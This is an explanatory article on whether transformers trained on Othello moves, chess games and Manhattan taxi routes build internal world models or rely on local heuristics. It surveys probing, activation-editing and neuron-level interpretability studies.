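# World models or surface heuristics in sequence models trained on Othello moves and taxi routes

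## The two test worlds and what "world model" means in them

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a list, as large language models do with text. Researchers have also trained much smaller networks on lists from closed worlds with fixed rules, and a good part of the argument about what sequence models learn has been about two of these worlds. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the moves of Othello games. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan.

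Othello-GPT, the network of Li and colleagues, starts with random weights. Its input is the names of squares in the order the players filled them, with no board, rules or colours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction is illegal in about one position in 10,000. The taxi networks, which *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) named TaxiGPT, have an error rate almost as low on street directions.

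Two explanations fit these scores. The network may work out where the discs are, or where the taxi is, and derive the legal moves from that. Or it may apply many regularities in the lists themselves, each right often enough that together they nearly always point to a legal move. The scores don't show which explanation is correct because, as Beckmann and colleagues stress, different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The difference may show when a list looks unlike anything in the training data, since regularities that held in training can fail on such a list.

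### How a transformer produces a prediction

Both networks are transformers, the design behind most large language models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how a transformer works by following one token, an item in the input list, through the network. The network first converts the token into a vector, a row of numbers (512 of them in Othello-GPT), and adds a code for the token's place in the list. The resulting vector is the start of the token's residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in, so the stream accumulates information from layer to layer.

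A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier places in the list. It computes a "query" vector from the current stream and a "key" vector from each earlier one, and measures how well they match. The better the match, the more of that earlier stream's content it copies into the current one. The other part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, works on the current stream alone. After the last layer, a final step turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

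Two features of this design limit what the network can compute. First, attention reaches only backwards, and only at the same depth, so layer 3 at one position can use what earlier positions computed before their own layer 3, but not their final results. Second, every prediction passes through the same fixed number of layers, which is eight in Othello-GPT. A person with a transcript would replay the game, updating the board after each move. A commenter on Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues' *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) said this takes up to 60 steps, each dependent on the one before. Eight layers are too few for that, so if Othello-GPT computes the board late in a game, it must do so in a more parallel way. Depth seems to matter for the taxi task too, where *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains from adding layers and almost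 none from widening the vectors.

### Othello

Black and White play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, with columns A to H and rows 1 to 8 from the top. The game starts with black discs on D5 and E4 and white discs on D4 and E5, and Black moves first. According to the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a move must outflank at least one opposing disc. To do this, the player puts a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of opposing discs lies between it and another disc of the player's own colour, along a row, column or diagonal. Every disc outflanked, in any direction, turns over to the player's colour. A player who cannot outflank any discs must pass. The game ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs wins, though winning doesn't matter in games of random moves.

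Suppose Black opens with D3. The white disc on D4 is now between black discs on D3 and D5, so it turns black. White's only remaining disc is on E5, and any legal reply must trap black discs in a straight line between E5 and the new disc. White has three legal moves: C5, which traps D5; E3, which traps E4; and C3, which traps D4 diagonally. If White plays C3, D4 turns white again. If Black then plays C4, D4 is between black discs on C4 and E4 and turns black once more.

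| Moves so far | Black discs | White discs | Legal next moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | D5, E4 | D4, E5 | C4, D3, E6, F5 |
| D3 | D3, D4, D5, E4 | E5 | C3, C5, E3 |
| D3, C3 | D3, D5, E4 | C3, D4, E5 | B3, C4, E6, F5 |
| D3, C3, C4 | C4, D3, D4, D5, E4 | C3, E5 | C5, E3 |

The disc on D4 has changed colour three times in three moves, but the list has never mentioned D4. It cannot, because Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that the starting discs occupy. The list shows which squares are occupied, since each of those 60 squares is full once its name has appeared, but it doesn't show the colours of the discs. As the Othello handbook chapter *Rules and notation* explains, a transcript gives the order of the moves but not the discs they turned over. Those flips have to be computed from all the moves together, and the legality of the next move depends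 on them.

### Manhattan

The taxi data start from pick-up and drop-off points released by New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission. Vafa and colleagues placed these on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and generated routes between the points by computer. Some networks trained on shortest paths, some on shortest paths calculated with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and some on random walks. Each route was written as the origin, the destination, a series of compass directions such as N, SW or E, and an end token. Every route had fewer than 100 directions, and no origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and the test data.

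At most one street leaves an intersection in any given direction, so the taxi's current intersection and the direction it takes determine where it goes next. The list names no intersections after the first two tokens, so a network that keeps track of the taxi has to follow each turn from the origin, using a street map that isn't in its input. Unlike Othello, where a short rule covers flips everywhere on the board, Manhattan has no short rule for where its streets run, and the network would have to store them more or less one by one.

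Researchers describe both worlds in terms of states and transition rules. A *state* consists of the facts that determine which continuations are possible. In Othello, these are the discs on the board and whose turn it is. (The number of moves played doesn't always show whose turn it is, because there is no token for a pass.) In Manhattan, the state is the current intersection paired with the destination, which is included because the end token is legal only there. This gives about 21 million states. A *transition rule* gives the next state *q*′ from the current state *q* and a move *a*, written δ(*q*, *a*) = *q*′. Vafa and colleagues treat each world as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and exactly one next state for each permitted move from a given state.

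A state does not include the moves that led to it. In Othello, the move sequences D3, C3, C4 and C4, C3, D3 produce the same board with White to move, so the same continuations are possible after both.

A *surface heuristic*, by contrast, is a local regularity that often lets a model predict correctly without computing the whole state. For example, every legal Othello move follows the rule "play next to an occupied square", but after the opening D3, 14 squares satisfy this rule and only three are legal. Combining it with enough other regularities, about particular squares and stages of the game, may rule out nearly all the illegal moves.

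### Why games and maps

The idea of using such worlds comes from Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They wanted to measure how accurately language models track the situation behind a text. This is hard to do with ordinary language because nobody can write down everything about the situation a paragraph describes. In chess, a simple program can give the exact position after every move and check any prediction against it.

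Researchers trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on up to 200,000 chess games, in a notation that gives each move as a starting square and an ending square. This notation lets them test whether the model tracks the pieces. If the model is given the first six moves of a game and then the square f1, where White's bishop stands, it should next predict a square that the bishop can reach. Predicting g1 would suggest that the model has not tracked the bishop, which cannot move sideways, and predicting g2 would suggest that it has missed the pawn in the way. The test positions came 51 to 100 moves into games whose openings were absent from the training data. The model with the most training predicted legal moves with high accuracy, but it did markedly worse when the researchers restricted its access to earlier moves. A chess player who can see the board has little need for those moves, but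 the model has to work out the position from them.

Toshniwal and colleagues judged their model by its predictions. Li, Hopkins and colleagues applied the idea to a simpler game and looked for a representation of the board inside the network. Vafa and colleagues also judged models by their predictions, but tested much longer sequences of them. Both later groups called what they were looking for a world model.

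### Three claims under one name

The term "world model" has no settled meaning, a problem that *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also points out. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds two overlapping uses in the literature, one concerned with understanding the world and the other with predicting how it will unfold. In the Othello and taxi debates, the term has stood for at least three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

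The weakest sense of "world model" is that *the state can be decoded* from the network's activations, the numbers in its residual streams. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels. To detect a feature, the probe computes **w** · **x** + *b*, where **x** is the activation vector and **w** and *b* are learned in training. A positive score means the probe classifies the feature as present. For an Othello square, which has three possible conditions, the probe computes three scores and picks the highest. If it also succeeds on games it was not trained on, the activations carry the information in an accessible form.

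A probe's success does not prove that the network computed the information itself. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, therefore call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple function of the raw input could not recover the same state. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026), a decoder recovered the state of affairs in simple stories with 98.1 per cent accuracy from a language model's inner activations, but a control using only the input embeddings reached 98.5 per cent. The decoder could combine the clues and apply the update rule by itself. A linear probe is much less powerful and so has less room to do this, but any probe raises the question of whether the network or the probe computed the state.

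A stronger claim is that *the state is used*. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a network whose activations fall into two parts, one of which contains the state while the later layers read only the other. A probe would find the state, and the state would make no difference to anything. Their test for use cuts the network in two at some layer. Let *z* be the activations there, *f*₂ the rest of the network, and *g* the simple function that reads the state from *z*. Let *h* pick out the aspect of the output that matters, say which squares the network treats as legal. The state has a causal role if some function φ₂ of the state alone gives the right answer:

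*h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = φ₂(*g*(*z*))

This should hold even for activations that no real game would produce, which is why interventions are important. In an intervention, researchers edit the activations during a run so that the probe decodes a different board, then check whether the model's predictions change to match that board.

The remaining claim, that *the outputs obey the world's rules over whole sequences*, concerns only behaviour. On Vafa and colleagues' definition, a model recovers its world if, after every valid list, it gives more than negligible probability to exactly the continuations that the true state allows. Checking only the next move can miss failures. The openings D3 and C4 lead to different boards, but White has the same three replies to both, so a model that confused the two boards would still predict a legal reply. The confusion could show up one move later, because C3 followed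 by B3 is legal after D3 but illegal after C4.

A claim about the inside of a network can be true when the claim about its outputs is false, and vice versa. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a lookup table could predict every board in noughts and crosses without containing anything we would call a model of the game. A network might also hold an accurate state and use it, yet still make errors when other activity overwhelms the signal. The three researchers' definition leaves out the effects of actions, so a network could meet it by representing the current board, without any rule for how a possible next move would change it.

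There are three positions on these claims. Li, Hopkins and colleagues hold that Othello-GPT forms an internal representation of the board and uses it to make its predictions. Lin and colleagues hold that it computes the board through many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, and that it probably has no compact algorithm in addition to these rules. Vafa and colleagues hold that a network can predict next moves almost perfectly and still have an incoherent model of the world, and that this is true of the taxi networks. The disagreement over Othello is narrower than the word "heuristics" suggests, since Lin and colleagues accept that probes can read the board and dispute only how the network computes it.

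## The case that the model tracks the board

On this view, Othello-GPT predicts legal moves by computing the current board and working out the moves from it. Li and colleagues argued for this in 2022, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) did so with much simpler tools in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Both groups rely mainly on experiments in which they changed a single disc in the network's internal board without changing the list of moves. The predictions changed to the moves that are legal on the altered board. Li and colleagues got this result even with boards that no legal list of moves can produce, which is hard to explain if the network only matches patterns in such lists.

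### Scores on games the network never saw

Li and colleagues trained the same network design separately on the 20 million random games and on about 140,000 championship games between human players. They took the championship games from two online archives and split them four to one between training and testing. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time after training on random games, 5.17 per cent after training on championship games, and 93.29 per cent without training. The much smaller size of the championship set is only one possible reason why training on it led to more illegal predictions than training on random games.

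A network could get such scores by memorising transcripts. To test this, the researchers trained a network on another set of 20 million random games, leaving out every game that opened with C4, one of Black's four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The network still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on test games it had never seen, so memorisation cannot explain its performance.

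Some boards in the test games may have come up in training, because different lists of moves can lead to the same board. Li and colleagues pointed out that this would hardly help the sceptic's case. To benefit from a repeated board, the network would have to treat two different lists alike because they lead to the same position, which is already much of what the researchers claim.

### Reading the board from the activations

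To look for the board inside the network, Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares. The probe takes the activation vector **x** at the latest move, after a given layer, and returns probabilities for black, white and empty. The linear version is

*p*(**x**) = softmax(*W***x**)

where *W* holds the learned weights and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. The two-layer version is

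*p*(**x**) = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂**x**))

Here *W*₂ produces an intermediate set of numbers, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and *W*₁ computes the three scores from the result. This lets the probe detect combinations of features that a linear probe cannot, such as when exactly one of two features is present.

The linear probes did badly, with an error rate of at least 20 per cent at every layer. On an untrained network, linear probes were wrong 27 to 29 per cent of the time, so training seemed to have made little difference. The two-layer probes did much better, with an error rate of 11.3 per cent after layer 1 and only 1.7 per cent after layer 7. On the untrained network, their error rate was about 26 per cent, hardly better than that of the linear probes.

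Probing an untrained network tests whether the probes are computing the board themselves. Even random weights preserve some trace of which moves the players made, so probes on that network beat always answering "empty", which is wrong about half the time. If a two-layer probe could compute the board from such traces, it should have done well on the untrained network too. It didn't, which suggests that training had put the board, or something close to it, into the activations. The test is not conclusive, because training might also make the record of moves easier for a probe to use.

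With two-layer probes of moderate size, Li and colleagues could read a square's state best when the square had been in that state for some time, but not for too long. They inferred that the network takes a while to settle on a change and later loses some of what it had computed.

### Changing one disc

To find out whether the decoded board affects the predictions, Li and colleagues edited it.

They began by running the network on an unfinished game and recording its predictions. The probes read a board *B* from the activations. The researchers then chose one square and a new colour for its disc, which gave a target board *B*′ identical to *B* everywhere else. Next they stopped the computation after layer 4 and adjusted the activation vector at the latest move by gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights. In this case the weights of both the network and the probe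 stayed fixed, and the activations changed:

**x**′ = **x** − α ∂*L*(*p*(**x**), *B*′)/∂**x**

*L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the target board, and α sets the step size. Each step moves the numbers in **x** in the direction that brings the reading closer to *B*′. After several steps, the probe's reading for the chosen square is the new colour.

One edit was not enough because the next layer takes in information from earlier moves in the sequence, where the activations still fit the old board. In one case that the researchers plotted, that layer turned the disc back to its original colour. They therefore repeated the edit after each later layer's computation, up to layer 8, and after a few rounds the network stopped reversing the change. The researchers then compared the network's top *N* predictions with the legal moves on *B*′, where *N* is the number of those legal moves.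 They counted every illegal move among the predictions and every legal move missing from them as an error.

Suppose the only move so far is D3. Black has discs on D3, D4, D5 and E4, White has one on E5, and White can play C3, C5 or E3. Now suppose we change D4 from black to white in the network's internal board. C3 is no longer legal on that board, because there is no black disc between it and E5. But White can now trap D3 by playing D2, D5 by playing D6, or E4 by playing F4. If the network's predictions depend on its internal board, it should stop predicting C3 and start predicting D2, D6 and F4, even though the input is still the single token D3.

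No legal game leads to the edited board. It has five discs, so Black must have made exactly one move. Every first move turns a white disc black, which would leave White with one disc, but this board has two white discs.

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to reachable boards and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. On the reachable boards, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position before the edits and 0.12 after, both measured against the target board. On the unreachable boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

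The network predicted the right moves even on the unreachable boards, so its representation seems able to describe arrangements of discs independently of the moves that produce them. This answers the objection that the network may store only a summary of the list of moves, and that the board comes from the probes, which have learned to translate such summaries. A summary should always correspond to some list, and no list leads to these boards.

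The edits worked best when they began at layer 4. According to the researchers, edits to the earliest layers do damage because those layers have not yet formed a reliable representation of the board, while edits that begin near the end leave too few layers to compute new moves. This is consistent with a network that computes the board in its first half and uses it in its second.

The same method can show which squares a prediction depends on. For every square *s*, the researchers changed the disc there and recorded how far the probability of the top move fell, from *p*₀ to *pₛ*. The difference *p*₀ − *pₛ* is the square's importance for that move, and they call a map of these values a latent saliency map. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares were also important, as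 one would expect after training on games in which players chose moves strategically.

The maps reflected the structure of the rule. A move that traps discs along one line needs both an opposing disc and a disc of the player's own colour beyond it, and changing either one made the move less likely. A move that traps discs along two lines stays legal if one line is broken, and in those cases changing a single disc did not rule it out.

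### Mine and yours

The 2022 results did not explain why a linear probe could not find the board if it was in the activations. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues also tried editing with linear probes and got worse results than with no edit. They concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

This conclusion surprised researchers who study the inner workings of networks. Many of them expected networks to store each feature as a direction in the space of activations, so that moving along the direction makes the feature stronger or weaker. Nanda writes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the two-layer probe was computing the board from some simpler linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation really was non-linear.

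Olah was right. Nanda noticed that some neurons became active on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc diagonally next to a black one on one player's turn, and to the same pattern with the colours swapped on the other's. The network seemed to be recording whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. This code makes sense for a network that has to predict the moves of both sides, because the rules are the same for both. If every disc on the board changed colour, Black's legal moves would become White's.

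The opening D3, C3, C4 shows how the two codes come apart.

| Moves so far | Next to move | Disc on D5 | Label of D5 | Disc on D4 | Label of D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | White | black | yours | black | yours |
| D3, C3 | Black | black | mine | white | yours |
| D3, C3, C4 | White | black | yours | black | yours |

The disc on D5 stays the same color but its label changes every turn, while the disc on D4 keeps the same label even though it changes color every turn.

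D5 holds a black disc in both of the first two rows, so a black/white probe has to give it a positive score both times. Let *m* be +1 when the network's code for the square is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours", and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Both *m* and *t* are −1 after D3 and +1 after C3. If the disc were white, *m* and *t* would have opposite signs, and the score would have to be negative. A linear probe that can read both features computes a score of the form *am* + *dt* + *b*. The two black cases score *a* + *d* + *b* and −*a* − *d* + *b*, and the two white cases score *a* − *d* + *b* and −*a* + *d* + *b*. Each pair adds up to 2*b*, but the black total would have to be positive and the white total negative, so no choice of weights can work.

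A two-layer probe does not have this limitation, because it can compute whether *m* and *t* have the same sign. Nanda suspected that the successful probes of 2022 had learned to do this. The failed linear probes could still distinguish empty squares from full ones. On a half-empty board, doing that and guessing each disc's colour at random would give 75 per cent accuracy, close to what they achieved.

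Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg solved this by training linear probes on the original Othello-GPT to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" rather than black, white or empty. The best probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time. Always choosing the most common state for a given square at a given point in the game would be right 61.8 per cent of the time. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and found nearly the same. In the table below, the error rates for "mine" and "yours" come from their network, and those for black and white come from Li and colleagues.

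| After layer | Linear probe, black/white | Two-layer probe, black/white | Linear probe, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9% | 11.3% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 20.6% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 21.1% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 21.6% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 22.2% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 23.1% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

With the right labels, the simpler probe is the more accurate one at every layer.

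The new code also made editing much easier. Instead of running gradient descent through a probe, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added a fixed vector to the residual stream at each layer:

**x**′ = **x** + α**v**

Here **v** is the probe's direction for a statement such as "D4 is mine", and α sets the strength of the push. On 1,000 test positions, this edit left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. The researchers could also remove a disc by pushing towards "empty". I think this is stronger evidence than the 2022 edits, even though the scores are almost the same.

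Gradient descent can search for any change in the activations that produces the desired reading, including ones that have little to do with how the network normally works. Adding one vector allows far fewer such changes.

Nanda and colleagues also found that linear probes could detect from the activations which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of up to 97 per cent. When they removed this "flipped" signal for one disc, the model's predictions shifted towards those for a board on which that disc had not turned, and the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

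One of their results fits the view less well. From about move 30 onwards, the full set of legal moves was often correct in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. If the network derives its moves from the board, the board should be complete first. Nanda and colleagues suggested that simpler shortcuts may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and many of those are legal. The board still influenced the moves then, since edits after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per position. The researchers hypothesized that the network has several mechanisms for finding legal moves, and that tracking the board is one of them.

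Nanda's blog post makes the boldest claim for this position, that the network "learned to model the underlying process that generated that data". Nanda also explains why Othello may be a favourable case for finding a world model. Two directions for each of 64 squares take up as many as 128 of the network's 512 dimensions. A set of crude heuristics would use far less capacity but perform worse. Othello-GPT can devote that much capacity to the board because predicting legal moves is its only task and the board is exactly what that task requires. A language model has many other things to predict, and Nanda expected it to form a world model only where the gain in accuracy justified the capacity used.

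### Smaller networks, larger networks and chess

Li's and Nanda's groups studied the same trained network and shared a member, Wattenberg, so it matters whether other researchers found the same thing in other networks.

Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with one to eight layers. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, still predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes recovered the board state from this network about as well as from the first layer of the larger ones.

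To test whether the networks used the board, the researchers took a position with two possible next moves. They ran the network on one move, edited a single layer so that the probe read the board produced by the other, and checked whether the output resembled a genuine run on that other move. The edit had no useful effect in the one-layer network, because only the final scoring step follows that layer and no later layer could work out moves from the board. A network with four layers and one head responded to the edits much as the eight-layer network did.

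The failure in the small network makes the successes more informative, because it shows that edits can fail even when probes can read the board. In the eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, where the probes were most accurate, probably because the network had already used the board by then.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, asked whether a network needs millions of random games to form such a representation. Nanda's methods had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that this network had been trained on too few games, so he turned to chess, where human games are plentiful. He trained networks with eight and 16 layers on 16 million games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many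 as in the set of human Othello games. The networks received each game one character at a time, in ordinary chess notation, and at least 99.6 per cent of their moves were legal.

A chess square has 13 possible states, since it can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Linear probes using the "mine" and "yours" labels identified the correct state 99.6 per cent of the time in the larger network and about 75 per cent of the time in an untrained one. Karvonen then found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square, which should delete it from the internal board. Before the edit, about 41 per cent of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92 per cent. The edited network also sometimes moved another piece onto the square,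 which would be legal only if the square were empty.

The edits were cruder than in Othello. Deleting one pawn made the probe's readout of the other pawns less distinct, and 8 per cent of the moves were still illegal. When Karvonen tried a range of edit strengths for each position, he found one that produced legal moves about 98 per cent of the time, so some of the illegal moves came from using the same strength for every position.

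Human games, unlike random ones, also depend on the players' skill. Karvonen's probes distinguished weak players' games from strong players' games with about 90 per cent accuracy, compared with about 70 per cent for an untrained network. He then computed the average difference between the activations in strong and weak games and added it to the network's activations during play. In games against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, starting from positions reached by 20 random moves, this raised the larger network's win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. One explanation is that the network had treated the random moves as weak play and predicted more weak moves. If so, it was tracking the players' skill as well as the position of the pieces.

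*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven kinds of language model on Othello, including much larger ones such as LLaMA-2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rates rose to between 3 and 6 per cent. Prior training on ordinary language did not help and often made the results worse.

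Yuan and Søgaard compared the models directly because they distrust probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and do not show how the squares relate to one another. For two models with activations *F*₁ and *F*₂ on the same games, they looked for the linear map *W* that brings *WF*₁ closest to *F*₂, then measured how similar *WF*₁ and *F*₂ were. Most similarity scores were between 75 and 95 per cent. In a separate test, the squares with the most similar internal vectors tended to be neighbours on the board.

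The authors consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, but that is doubtful, because two models trained on the same lists could resemble each other by learning the same surface heuristics. The models compared had also seen only 20,000 games, and between 24 and 38 per cent of their predictions on random games were still illegal, so what they shared was not an accurate knowledge of the rules. The legal-move scores show that many designs can learn the task, but the case that they track the board still depends on the edits.

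### A common code for the squares

A linear probe for the whole board consists of 192 directions, three for each square. It doesn't show that D4 and D5 are both squares, or that "mine" means the same on both. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for a connection between these directions in Othello-GPT in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*.

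Their probe learns one vector **r**ₛ for each square *s* and one vector **f**꜀ for each condition *c* (mine, yours or empty). It also learns a map that turns the network's activations into a grid of numbers **B**. The score for condition *c* on square *s* is

score(*s*, *c*) = **r**ₛᵀ **B** **f**꜀

so the same three condition vectors have to serve for all 64 squares. This probe was 99 per cent accurate with 56,582 learned numbers, whereas the ordinary linear probe needs 98,304. The saving was not just a matter of compression. When the researchers shrank the linear probe to the same size by a standard method that makes no assumptions about squares and colours, its accuracy fell to 85 per cent.

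The square vectors also formed a rough map. When the researchers looked up the squares whose vectors were most similar to each square's, about 60 per cent were its neighbours on the board, and most of the others lay on the same row, column or diagonal. Li and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2022, when they plotted their probes' weights and got a distorted grid. To check whether the games or the probe's design could have produced the pattern, Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards and trained the probe again. The distance between two squares, in rows and columns, accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the similarity of their vectors in Othello-GPT, but only 24 per cent with the random codes.

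Edits based on the new probe left almost no errors, even when the researchers changed several squares at once. But they searched for the best edit strength separately in each position, so the result shows what a well-tuned edit can do. Ordinary linear edits did about equally well under the same conditions.

Lee and colleagues use a probe to show that Othello-GPT's directions can be broken down into squares and colours, but they had to know what structure to look for, and they do not claim that the model itself stores the two separately. They leave open how the network computes the board. A network could work out each square with a separate set of rules and still record the results in a common code.

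## The case that the model applies many local rules

Probes and edits divide Othello-GPT's task into two steps, working out the board from the list of moves and then the legal moves from the board, but they don't show how the network does either one. Lin and colleagues' best guess is that it uses many local rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than a compact algorithm that treats every square alike. They reached this view in 2024 in a training programme run by Nanda and presented it as an interim report. They could not rule out that the network also has a compact algorithm.

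### A rule about four squares

The easier part of computing the board is to record which squares are full. Lin and colleagues traced this to the network's first layer, where one attention head brings in the square played one move ago and another brings in the square played two moves ago. They conjectured that other heads do the same for older moves. For the colours, which the list does not show, the researchers found a rule that runs as follows:

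*If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".*

When active, a single neuron in layer 1 marks those squares by pushing the residual stream in the directions that the probes read as "yours" for them. (Lin and colleagues number the eight layers from 0 to 7.) A neuron in layer 0 suppresses the layer 1 neuron by default. Three attention heads detect whether B4 came earlier in the list, and if it did, they switch off the layer 0 neuron.

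The rule is a reasonable guess. D4 is a starting square and always full, so if B4 and C4 are also full, the discs from A4 to D4 form an unbroken line. A4 is often legal because it traps discs in that line, and those discs then belong to the player who has just moved. If that player is White, it is now Black's turn and "yours" means white. But the rule doesn't take the discs' colours into account, so it can be wrong.

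| B4, C4, D4 before the move | B4, C4, D4 after the move | Squares the rule mislabels |
|---|---|---|
| black, black, white | white, white, white | none |
| black, white, black | white, white, black | D4 |
| white, black, white | white, black, white | C4 |
| white, black, black | white, black, black | C4 and D4 |

In the last two cases A4 traps nothing in row 4, so discs in column A or on a diagonal must make it legal.

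Lin and colleagues found that when the rule misfires on B4 or C4, the network still reaches the right label but takes more layers to do so. Other rules favor the correct label and eventually outweigh the mistake. Across the board as a whole, the probe's reading for a given square often rises and falls several times between layers 0 and 4 and mostly settles around layer 5, as one would expect if the network were adding up many rules that are usually right. This is weaker evidence than the neuron, because the researchers read every layer with a probe trained on layer 6, and some of the fluctuation may come from that mismatch.

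The neuron does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, so the network would need other neurons for other lines. Lin and colleagues worked out only this one colour rule in detail, which is limited evidence for a claim about how the network computes all 64 squares.

### Neurons that recognise legal moves

The evidence is much broader for the step from the board to the legal moves. Lin and colleagues use the term "board pattern" for each line of discs that makes a move legal. A corner has three lines running from it, and a move there can trap one to six discs along each, which makes 18 patterns. The researchers counted 1,036 patterns for the whole board.

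They then treated each neuron as a detector that is "on" when its activation passes a threshold, and compared it with the patterns present in 60,000 positions. To score a detector they used F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of its alarms that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of real cases that it catches:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An F1 score above 0.99 is possible only if precision and recall are both above 98 per cent. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each scored above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. In layers 4 to 6, such single-move neurons covered 75.2 per cent of the 1,036 patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6 per cent when the researchers relaxed the conditions and accepted neurons with an F1 score above 0.9. A neuron usually responds to several patterns, so these figures don't mean that each pattern has its own neuron.

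To test whether the neurons affect the model's predictions, the researchers switched them off in games that contained their patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5 per cent and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. The effect is small, perhaps because other neurons support the same move. In layer 7, switching off a pattern neuron instead raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 per cent, so these neurons suppress legal moves. Lin and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on random games, which rewards giving every legal move the same probability. Without the suppression, a move that several patterns support might receive too high a probability.

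These neurons are local, but they detect board patterns that include the colours of the pieces, whereas the A4 rule only estimates colours from which squares are occupied. Whenever one of these patterns is present, the move is legal, so a neuron that detects it reliably is checking part of the board state rather than applying a surface heuristic.

Nor does the length of the list show that the network lacks a general rule. Applying the one rule of Othello to every square, direction and distance on an eight-by-eight board gives exactly 1,036 patterns. (That total includes 76 patterns for moves to the four starting squares, which are never empty. Without them, the single-move neurons' coverage would be about 81 per cent.)

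Other neurons look more like rules of thumb. Some, called "clock neurons", fire according to how many moves the players have made, regardless of which moves. This could help the network predict legal moves, because corners and edges are impossible or unlikely early in a random game and more often legal later. Lin and colleagues did not establish how the network uses these neurons. They also saw that illegal squares next to a disc tend to score higher than other illegal squares, which suggests that the network gives some weight to the crude rule "play next to an occupied square".

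A bag of heuristics could explain why Othello-GPT is occasionally wrong, though Lin and colleagues left this for later work. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) have since measured the total probability the network gives to illegal moves, using 1,000 games. This total is small but grows during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. That fits a collection of rules that handles crowded boards less well, but it would also fit a more systematic computation that accumulates errors as the list of moves gets longer.

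### Extracting the rules automatically

Lin and colleagues checked neurons against patterns they had chosen in advance. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), whose team included two of the same researchers, automated the search for each neuron's rule. They trained a decision tree for every neuron on 6,000 games. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position, such as whether E2 is "yours" or whether the last move flipped G2. Each path through the tree that ends in a high activation becomes a rule that joins its conditions with "and", and the neuron's full description joins these rules with "or".

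Singh and colleagues scored each tree by *R*², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree accounts for. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons scored above 0.7. Neurons that fit simple rules were most common in layers 5 and 6, where the network turns the board into moves. When the researchers replaced these neurons with the output of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well. Removing the neurons instead sharply reduced its performance, most of all in layers 5 and 6.

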